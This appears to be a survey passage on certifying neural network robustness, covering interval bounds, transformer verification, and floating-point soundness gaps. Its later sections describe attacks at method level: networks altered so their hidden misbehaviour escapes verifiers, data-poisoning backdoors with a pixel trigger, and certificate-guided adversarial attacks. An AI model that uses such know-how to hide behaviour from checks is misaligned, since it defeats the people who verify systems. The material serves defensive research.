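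*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) contrasts training on interval bounds with adversarial training, which attacks each training input and trains on the altered version. An attack may miss the worst input, so adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case error, whereas interval bounds overestimate it. Adversarial training usually produces networks that are more accurate but harder to certify than those trained only on bounds, and the best current methods combine the two.

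Melis and colleagues add a second network, the teacher, which has already had adversarial training. The new network learns to give attacked inputs the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while interval bounds keep it certifiable. In a like-for-like comparison, this method raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over one that copies the teacher's internal features.

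Surprisingly, loose interval bounds work better for training than tighter linear ones. One explanation that Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Training with interval bounds also produces networks for which those bounds are fairly tight.

The certified-training benchmark of *VNN-COMP 2026* gives results for six recent networks. A radius of 2/255 means each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 steps. All results are percentages of the test images.

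| Images and radius | Network | Correct label | Correct and certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

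The standard networks have much lower ordinary accuracy than networks trained only for accuracy. The latter can label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84% for the standard network at a radius of 2/255 and 57% at 8/255.

At the larger radius, the standard network labels 21.7% of the images correctly without getting a certificate. Only 1.3% are timeouts, so the verifier found a real counterexample for nearly all the others, and a faster verifier would certify few more images.

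At 2/255, timeouts matter much more. The wide network's certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower than the standard one's, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If every unsettled claim were true, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. So the wide network may be more robust, even though fewer of its claims have a proof.

### Why transformers are harder

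An ordinary ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. The attention layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound a product q·k without knowing either factor exactly.

If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the product is at most q and also at most k. Earlier verifiers used only one of these two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them. The smaller of q and k is a better bound than either, but it isn't linear, and keeping track of every such choice through a whole transformer would take exponential time. They therefore rewrite it with a ReLU, which in this example gives

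q·k ≤ q − ReLU(q − k).

Verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLU. Since ReLU(q − k) is at least a(q − k) for any a between 0 and 1, the product is at most (1 − a)q + ak. The old bounds correspond to a = 0 and a = 1, and the verifier can now search for the value of a that works best for the claim it is checking.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model, with 140 verification tasks per model. The new bounds were more precise on most tasks and took an acceptable amount of time to compute. But they are still approximations, so the method can fail to certify a true claim.

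Verifiers that scale to large networks usually have this limitation, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes in an appendix on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The method tries to certify that GPT-2's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety factor of 1.5, and 40% with a factor of 2. The larger factor removed all the false certificates that tests had revealed, but its size comes from those tests and not from a proof, so the method isn't strictly sound.

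### Text has no small changes

A word can't change by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can, so to define input robustness for text, we have to choose which edits count as small. One option is to list permitted edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Another is to measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside the network.

If we choose a list of edits, the ball becomes a finite set of sentences. The margin is then the label's smallest lead over any rival label across these sentences. Formula robustness still applies, because scores can change by tiny amounts even when the inputs can't. In principle, we can settle every claim with a non-zero margin by computing each sentence's scores precisely enough.

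In practice there are too many sentences to check one by one. If each of 20 words can be kept or replaced with one of eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰ sentences, or about 10¹⁹. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every permitted input. If any text of ten tokens is allowed, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ inputs. The paper therefore argues for sets of inputs with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as those that follow a simple grammar. It also argues that Lipschitz bounds are poorly suited to text because they depend on distances between embeddings rather than on the strings themselves, and because they stop attention from making the sharp distinctions between tokens that some tasks need.

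A common shortcut is to draw a box around the embeddings of all the permitted edits and verify the whole box. A certificate for the box covers every edit. But the box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, and a counterexample may be one of those points.

The safeNLP benchmark uses such boxes for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and for medical queries. For each sentence, its designers generated variants with changed letters, changed words or a new phrasing, and took the smallest box containing their embeddings. Each claim is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of these claims, as the earlier table shows, but the refutations don't show that the classifier would mislabel a real sentence. The certificates cover only paraphrases whose embeddings fall inside the box, and the language model that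 computes the embeddings isn't part of the verified network.

### Contexts of any length

Most verifiers for text also require a fixed input length, and they need more computation as that length grows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this for some recurrent models, which read one token at a time and summarise the past in a state of fixed size. Models such as Mamba and minGRU multiply every number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1 at each token and then add a new term, so old information fades.

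Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the new term is uncertain by 0.01. If the state is uncertain by r, it will be uncertain by 0.9r + 0.01 after the next token. If the uncertainty starts at zero, it grows towards 0.1 and never exceeds it. In the real models the factor also depends on the input, which adds another term, but the uncertainty still settles at a value that a computer can calculate directly.

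The resulting certificates hold however many times a passage is repeated before a document, even if each copy contains different small changes. The permitted changes can include synonyms, with a box around each word and up to eight of its neighbours. This is consistent with the proof by Bournez and colleagues that reachability is undecidable for networks that run without a step limit, because Xie and Alanwar's bounds can be inconclusive.

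On one task, small minGRU-type models trained to have such certificates kept more than 80% ordinary accuracy in every run, and the certified share was within a few points of that for the document alone. With the same training objective, Mamba fell below 78% accuracy in two of three runs.

The method works less well for older recurrent designs. Xie and Alanwar construct a small LSTM whose state hardly moves when its inputs change slightly, but interval bounds on that state still grow to a width of at least 0.94, however small the input changes are.

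Their certificates apply to the network as a function of real numbers, not to the program that runs it. Tools that analyse the program's code answer far fewer questions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight such tools on 912 verification problems about neural network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%.

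## Tests of verifiers: whether a proof about the ideal network holds for the running program

Most verifiers prove claims about an ideal network, but the running program rounds almost every result. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the implementation gap. A certificate can still hold for the running program if the verifier has proved that the label's score exceeds every other score by a large enough margin.

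### From a margin to a running program

Suppose label c's lead over its closest rival differs by at most η between the ideal and the deployed network at every input in the ball. If the ideal network has margin h, c's lead in the deployed network is at least h − η throughout the ball. So if h > η, the deployed network also assigns c to every input in the ball.

For example, suppose the dog photograph has a margin of 0.3 and rounding changes the lead by at most 0.001. Then "dog" leads by at least 0.299 in the program. With a margin of 0.0002, the claim about the ideal network would still be true, but the program might put "wolf" ahead by as much as 0.0008.

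A verifier that returns only "true" doesn't distinguish these cases, because it has shown only that h is positive. Formula robustness guarantees that small enough changes are harmless, but not that the program's rounding errors are small enough. To check that, the user needs a number for how large a change is harmless.

Many verifiers already compute a lower bound on the lead. When interval-halving certified the two-neuron network with c = 0.4, its lowest bound was 0.05, so the certificate covers any program whose lead stays within 0.05 of the ideal one. A verifier that reports only yes or no can also test the stronger claim that h is greater than η. We subtract η from the score of c in the last layer and verify the claim as usual.

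This is the strongest practical argument for certifying only claims with a margin. The restriction excludes true claims with margins between 0 and η, but a proof about the ideal network doesn't guarantee that those claims hold for the running program.

The annual competition's scoring rules give tool developers a similar reason to want a margin. The organisers check counterexamples by running one fixed version of one program. They concede in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this makes results reproducible but can't provide an "implementation-independent notion of validity" near a boundary. A tool that correctly proves an ideal claim with a margin of 10⁻⁸ could therefore lose points if rounding in the reference run produces a violation.

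Rounding can also make a counterexample fail. Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C code and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 false claims, none of the counterexamples worked in the C program. This is less of a problem for users, who can test a counterexample by running their program on it once.

### Wrong certificates caused by rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that wrong certificates can occur in practice. They trained image classifiers to resist attacks and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory but relies on a solver that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They then ran the classifiers with five implementations of the convolutional layers, all available through the machine-learning library PyTorch. For the implementations they attacked,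 they found pairs of images that exposed a false certificate. MIPVerify had certified the first image, and the second lay inside the certified ball around it, but the program gave the two images different labels.

To find these pairs, Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of natural images until the verifier's verdict was about to change. At that point the margin is so small that rounding can determine the label. They prove that such inputs exist for any continuous network that is input-robust at some input of a class and doesn't assign that class to every input. As the reference input moves, the margin for that class changes continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through every value in between, including arbitrarily small positive ones. An attacker who picks the reference input can therefore look for a true claim whose margin is smaller than the rounding error.

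Jia and Rinard warn that "ad hoc patches or parameter tuning" can't fix the problem. A minimum margin would be another such patch if 10⁻⁵ were only a guess. It works only with a bound η proven for the implementation in use. The five implementations had different errors, and one of them uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but produces larger errors.

Zombori and co-authors (2021) instead exploited rounding inside the verifier, building networks with hidden behavior that a verifier could miss because of its solver's numerical errors. If a verifier's lower bound on the lead may be too high by as much as ζ, that bound must exceed η + ζ for the certificate to hold for the running program. Verifiers that round every lower bound down and every upper bound up don't need the extra ζ, and for a time this rounding seemed sufficient.

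### Why the order of additions matters

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that careful rounding in the verifier isn't enough, because a deployed network may add its numbers in a different order. They illustrate this with the number 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only the even ones just above it. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't fit, and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result,

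(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Each unit of a neural network may add up hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor splits such a sum among many parallel cores, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. Cordeiro and colleagues add that some systems automatically choose between several convolution algorithms, or merge layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, doesn't specify the order of operations, so one network file describes many slightly different programs.

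Interval arithmetic with careful rounding always covers the exact sum, but it may not cover the result another program computes. A verifier that adds in the first order above rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2, so its final interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both possible results. A verifier that adds in the second order doesn't need to round, and it concludes that the result is exactly 1. That is the ideal sum, but a program that uses the first order computes a different result.

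Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the ideal network's output, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic and several refinements of it can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

### A digit classifier that depends on its computer

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of a classifier for handwritten digits. Each behaves normally in some computing environments and gives wrong labels in others. The errors depend on the precision of the arithmetic in two versions and on the order of additions in the other three. Because the environment triggers the errors, an affected program mislabels almost every image, not just specially chosen ones.

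Accuracy on test images was 98.11% with the altered behavior off and 0.11% with it on. Szász and colleagues tested the three order-based versions in all eight combinations of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one version had an accuracy of 0.11% with a batch size of one and 98.11% with a batch size of ten.

They then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers, including MIPVerify and two members of the CROWN family. One verifier ran in three configurations, for ten configurations in total. Each configuration checked 100 images and passed a test only if it certified none of them.

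| What the altered network responds to | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In the precision test, each verifier received the version that misbehaves at a precision other than the verifier's own. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder order-based version partly to luck, because the methods that passed are not guaranteed to cover every order.

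The last row is weaker evidence than the others. None of the eight environments triggered the hardest version, so the verifiers missed a possible behavior that nobody observed. Szász and colleagues still count this as a failure, since users can rarely list every order their system might use. The precision results don't have this weakness, because both precisions are in common use.

Many of these certificates may be true of the ideal network. In the hardest version, for example, the network behaves normally under exact arithmetic, so checking the same formula with exact fractions wouldn't help. Requiring a larger ideal margin wouldn't help either, because somebody chose the weights so that the deployed lead differs from the ideal one by more than the whole margin.

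### Who controls η

In Jia and Rinard's attack on a fixed network, the adversary chooses the input, rounding errors stay small, and a modest minimum margin defeats the attack. But an adversary who controls the weights can make the rounding error η as large as the lead, so the margin argument needs an independent bound on η. A user who downloads a network from a stranger therefore can't assume that rounding is harmless, or rely on tests the stranger ran on one computer.

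Numerical analysis provides a simple one. If a program adds n numbers, in any order, its error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 50, the error is at most about 0.0023 in single precision and 4 × 10⁻¹² in double precision.

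The bound depends on the sizes of the numbers, not their order, so an attacker can't evade it by reordering them. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ the bound is about 4, which is larger than the computed result of 0 or 1, so that result means very little. More generally, if an altered network gives a wrong label in some permitted environment, any valid η for those environments is at least as large as the margin. The rule h > η then rules out a certificate, even if no one has found the hidden behavior.

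Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of summation that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard. But a certifier needs only an upper limit on the error. An overestimate reduces the number of certificates it can issue but doesn't make any of them false. The reduction could be considerable in a deep network, since errors from early layers pass through all the later ones. The bound also has to include the errors of multiplication and activation functions, and it has to suit the algorithm used. Winograd's method, for instance, computes different intermediate quantities rather than just reordering the usual sum.

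Measured errors are usually much smaller than guaranteed bounds. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking the results of neural network computations across different hardware, combines guaranteed bounds for standard floating-point arithmetic with tighter thresholds based on percentiles of measured errors. These thresholds help spot suspicious results, but they can't replace a guaranteed η when an adversary chose the weights, because the measurements may not have been taken in the environment that triggers the hidden behavior.

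### Fixing the arithmetic

Another way to control η is to have the certificate cover fewer programs. If the order of operations, precision and rounding rules never change, a verifier can follow exactly the same steps as the program, and interval arithmetic is practically sound. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. Such a certificate is valid only for that environment, so a new library version or batch size may require a new check.

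Fixed-point arithmetic removes much of the problem. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, such as 1/256, so adding them gives the same result in any order, provided the total never exceeds the available range. Multiplication may still need rounding, but each rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard also recommend quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with integers, often of 8 bits.

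A quantised network computes a somewhat different function from the original, so the user has to verify the quantised version or bound the difference between the two. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this requires different methods from those of the usual real-number verifiers. Wurm's survey of the theory showed that finite-precision verification can also have higher worst-case complexity.

The most direct approach is to verify the program's code. Rounding can break even very simple properties. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But Manino and colleagues found that in single precision it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x about 0.000003 larger. A verifier for C code can find this error, which a proof about the ideal function wouldn't reveal.

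Such tools don't yet scale to useful networks. On average, the eight tools in that study gave correct verdicts on 42% of the problems about single layers, but on less than 10% in every category of whole networks. The average was 3% for networks that learned control tasks and zero for a group of networks that estimate probability densities. These networks had only 64 to 512 neurons. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371 out of 912, but it also gave 121 wrong ones, all reporting errors that didn't exist.

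Progress has been uneven. ESBMC, another of the tools, solved 162 problems in its 2024 version with no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version solved only 114, again with none wrong.

### Proving that the certifier's code is correct

A theorem about a certifier's method doesn't rule out errors in its code. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three such errors in the published code for the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues. These networks certify a label by comparing its lead in score with a bound on how fast the scores can change.

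The first was in the calculation of that bound, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to a length to avoid dividing by zero. This made the result far too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that barely affected how fast its scores could change. At a radius of 1.58, the certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly labelled and certified, compared with 62.8% for Leino and colleagues' own robustly trained network. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples to the certificates for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

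The second error concerned ties. The code was meant to leave the winning class out of its list of rivals, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. When all the classes tied, no rivals remained, and the certifier approved the label for any radius. A certifier may leave such a borderline claim unsettled, but it must not approve it. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that produce such ties, and Tobler and colleagues found some for classifiers of digits, clothing and small photographs. Exact ties are extremely rare in ordinary data, so routine testing would probably never reveal the error.

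The third error came from rounding. For networks with extremely small weights, the computed limit on the scores' rate of change was zero, and the certifier then approved every label for every radius.

Even without these errors, the method for computing the bound wasn't sound. It estimates how much a matrix can stretch a vector by applying the matrix repeatedly to a trial vector and measuring the stretch, which can never exceed the true maximum. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and computes an upper bound from the sizes of the entries. For example, if a matrix doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the maximum stretch is 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the old method gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, while Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. A certifier can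 stop Gram iteration at any step and still have a valid bound.

The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The proof shows that whenever the program certifies a label, no input within the stated distance gets a different label. It assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic can't produce a false certificate.

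The proved code provides extra assurance and issued only slightly fewer certificates than the original code. The table compares the two on the same networks. The last column gives the time needed to compute the bounds once. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

| Test set and radius | Correct label | Certified, proved code | Certified, original code | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
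| Digits (MNIST), 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 min |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 83.70% | 20 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 h |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low mainly because the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and such networks do poorly on photographs.

Tobler and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that their proof treats the classifier as an ideal network. The certifier avoids rounding errors by using exact fractions, but the network it certifies is still subject to them, so the user still needs a bound on η.

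*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) closes much of this gap. It presents the first certifier of this type that accounts for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's. On every model tested except the one for CIFAR-10, this only slightly reduced the share of test images that were both correctly labelled and certified. The paper compares its method with ERAN, which it describes as the only other public verifier that is sound for floating-point networks of this size. But ERAN includes four of the methods that Szász and colleagues tested, and all four missed the precision-based version and the hardest order-based one. Anyone claiming floating-point soundness therefore has to state which precisions and orders of operations the claim covers.

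### Hidden counterexamples

Testing a verifier for false certificates is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to many of the questions. In the annual competition, a wrong "proved" result goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every claim in a benchmark of vision transformers, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

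*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to have known counterexamples that are hard to find. The training has two conflicting goals, which are to make the network mislabel one chosen input in the ball and to make it resist attacks everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with much more effort than a verifier usually spends, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. This left 206 false claims about 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. They also included claims without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every claim was false.

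| Verifier | False claims certified |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | up to 10 |
| NeuralSAT | up to 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

The results for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT depended on how each verifier split the problem. PyRAT and the newer Marabou couldn't read the transformer networks, where the older Marabou made 19 of its 29 errors.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason, because both relied on the same software library to compute bounds. For layers that average patches of an image, the library assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when this wasn't so. Its developers have since corrected the error. Two verifiers that agree are therefore not always independent witnesses. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, though its developers suspected the connection to an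 external solver.

Exact ties did not cause these failures, and rounding probably didn't either. Training targeted a lead of about 0.01 for the wrong class at the hidden counterexample, far more than the usual rounding error in such a small network. Requiring a minimum margin doesn't protect against such errors, because a faulty bound can be wrong by any amount.

Zhou and colleagues' method became the basis of a competition benchmark in 2025. Verifiers still give wrong answers. In the regular part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. An early prototype called Agate had 955. Five of the 13 tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had none.

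A verifier can also output a proof that a simpler program checks, so that users need to trust only the checker. Marabou can already produce such proofs for some kinds of network. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which brings back the rounding problem. Another checker, written in a language called Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. *VNN-COMP 2026* names mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. A proof still has to establish a margin larger than η unless it describes the arithmetic of the program that runs the network.

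## Attack experiments: what an adversary can do to a certified system

An attacker can defeat a system that relies on certificates even if the verifier is sound and rounding errors stay below the margin. The attacker can alter a photograph by more than the certified radius, so that the system certifies a wrong label. The attacker can also use the certificates to search for small alterations that change the label, or make the system withhold so many labels that it is no longer useful. These attacks need different kinds of access, from a full copy of the network to a small share of its training data.

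### True certificates for wrong labels

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which searches for an altered image that still looks natural to a person but gets a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. The changes are large but smooth, and mostly make areas lighter or darker without shifting their colours. The attacker needs full access to the network.

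Ghiasi and colleagues first attacked classifiers protected by randomized smoothing, which labels an image by taking a vote over noisy copies of it. When the classifier returned a label, one version of the attack always succeeded, and a version that changed only brightness succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Images | Noise level σ | Radius for ordinary images | Radius for wrong labels on altered images |
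|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger radii than the ordinary images at every noise level, but on ImageNet they had clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels. To save time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

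They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that uses interval and linear bounds. At a radius of 2/255, between 46% and 50% of the altered images got a wrong label with a certificate, on average over each group of networks. At 8/255, about 33% did. In both cases, these shares are higher than the share of ordinary images that got the correct label with a certificate. (The paper's text puts the success rate at 2/255 at roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table.)

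A more recent attack needs much smaller changes. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) change only the parts of an image that matter most for its label, and follow the outlines of objects to make the edits harder to see. Their attacker also has full access, including the noise level. For each classifier and noise level, they tested the attack on 100 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified.

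In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a certificate of radius 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of length 13.28, while the new attack obtained one of radius 1.23 with a change of length 4. Against a combination of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, the new attack caused wrong labels for nearly 100% of the images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong class, the new attack succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. DensePure, a newer defence that removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image, was the most resistant, but the success rate against it still ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the noise level and how large a change Vo and colleagues allowed.

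A change of length 4 is ten times a radius of 0.40, but it can still be small at every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and moving each by less than three of its 255 steps can produce a change of that length. Vo and colleagues' edits are more concentrated. In a user study, participants picked these images as more natural than the Shadow Attack's in between 58% and 74% of their choices. The study compared the two attacks only with each other, so it doesn't measure how often people would notice that someone had altered an image.

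None of these results contradicts a theorem, as both groups of researchers stress. The certificate for an altered photograph covers the ball around that photograph, and the original lies outside it. Robustness claims also don't cover whether a label is correct.

We can also calculate the minimum distance the attacker has to move the input. Suppose the system certifies "dog" for the original photograph with radius R₀, and "wolf" for the altered version with radius R₁. The two balls can't overlap, because an input in both would have both labels. The two photographs must therefore be at least R₀ + R₁ apart. In the example above, the radii add up to 1.63, well below the actual distance of 4.

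This attack does not depend on borderline claims. If "wolf" leads by a wide margin throughout the ball around the altered photograph, the claim is robustly true, and a quasi-decision procedure would have to certify it. Attacks based on rounding instead make the certificate itself false. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports success rates of up to 15% for such an attack on a neural network.

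### Certificates as a guide for the attacker

An attacker who wants to avoid detection will usually prefer the smallest change that alters the label. A certificate narrows the search for that change. If an image is labelled "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker can skip every change shorter than 0.5. Once the attacker has found an altered image labelled "wolf", the certificate for "wolf" also shows how far they can move that image back towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

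Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack based on this idea in *Et Tu Certifications*. For smoothed classifiers, they assume that the attacker can compute gradients and knows the noise level, though an estimate of it also worked. They report that the attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The table compares the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that doesn't use certificates. The last column shows how far the changes typically exceeded the certified radius of the original image.

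| Images | σ | Success, guided / PGD | Median length, guided / PGD | Excess over certified radius, guided / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% |
| MNIST | 1 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% |
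| ImageNet | 1 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% |

The medians include only successful attacks. On ImageNet, the guided attack failed much more often, so some of its advantage may come from succeeding mainly on easy images. The comparison is fairer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the success rates are similar. There, the guided attack reduced the median length by 7% to 15%. It also took about 5 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 50.

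A defender can use the same numbers to bound an image's critical radius, which must lie between its certified radius and the length of the smallest successful change found. On CIFAR-10, the critical radius is therefore typically at most 1.56 times the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates confidential. Operators should also withhold the class probabilities, because anyone who knows these and the noise level can calculate the radius. One remedy for borderline inputs was to report the largest radius proved so far instead of a verdict on a fixed radius. That remedy conflicts with this advice, because it would give the attacker the number that this attack uses.

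Secrecy does not protect against an attacker who has a copy of the network and can compute the certificates. It may slow down an attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers. But each time the system withholds a label, the attacker learns that the input failed the check, and can use a series of such answers to locate the point where certification fails.

Requiring a minimum certified radius makes the guided attack harder. The attack's smallest changes end just past the decision boundary, where the wrong label has only a small certified radius. If the system returns a label only when the radius is at least r, the attacker has to change the photograph by at least R₀ + r to get a wrong label. However, a larger r makes it easier to force the system to refuse.

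### Forcing the system to withhold labels

Suppose the system requires a radius of 0.5 and certifies the label "dog" for a photograph with a critical radius of 0.8. If an attacker first moves the photograph by 0.4 towards the nearest input with another label, the critical radius falls to 0.4. The label is still "dog", but the claim for radius 0.5 is now false, so the system withholds the label.

Leino, Zhang and colleagues call defences of this kind over-cautious in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022). The system rejects the altered photograph even though it has the same label as every valid input within the permitted distance. The researchers show that the problem affects both complete and incomplete verifiers, and demonstrate it against leading certified defences. The attacker changes only the input and doesn't interfere with training.

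If the system checks radius r and the attacker can move inputs by up to d, a label is safe from this attack only if its critical radius is greater than r + d. If both are 0.5, the critical radius must be greater than 1. In the earlier ImageNet results for randomized smoothing, the highest share of images with a correct, certified label fell from 49% at radius 0.5 to 37% at radius 1. So for at least 12% of the images, the best classifier for radius 0.5 gave such a label with no guarantee that it would still give one after a change of length 0.5.

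As with the two-neuron network, the attacker doesn't need an exact tie, so a rule for borderline claims can't prevent these refusals.

Vo and colleagues counted how often the system refused to give a label when their attack failed to obtain a certificate for a chosen wrong class. Against a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5, changes of length 2 made the system refuse to label 84% of the images it had previously certified. With changes of length 10, the share fell to 45%. At σ = 0.25, the share never exceeded 20%. A change too small to produce a certified wrong label may therefore still be enough to make the system withhold the correct one.

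An attacker who can influence training can also plant a hidden weakness that a trigger in the input activates. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) use a white square of four by four pixels in the corner of an image as the trigger. Certification usually fails when the attacker adds this square to an image. Other images get almost as many certificates as they would without the attack, so routine tests reveal little.

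The experiments tested attackers who control the whole training process, such as a supplier that sells trained networks, and attackers who can only add data. The latter added images with the trigger and random labels, amounting to 1% of the ordinary training data. The table shows the share of images with the trigger that got a certificate. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and the radius is the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

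| Images and radius | What the attacker controls | Victim's training method | Certified, normal network | Certified, attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | all of training | chosen by the attacker | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.02 | 1% added data | ordinary | 88.3% | 15.6% |
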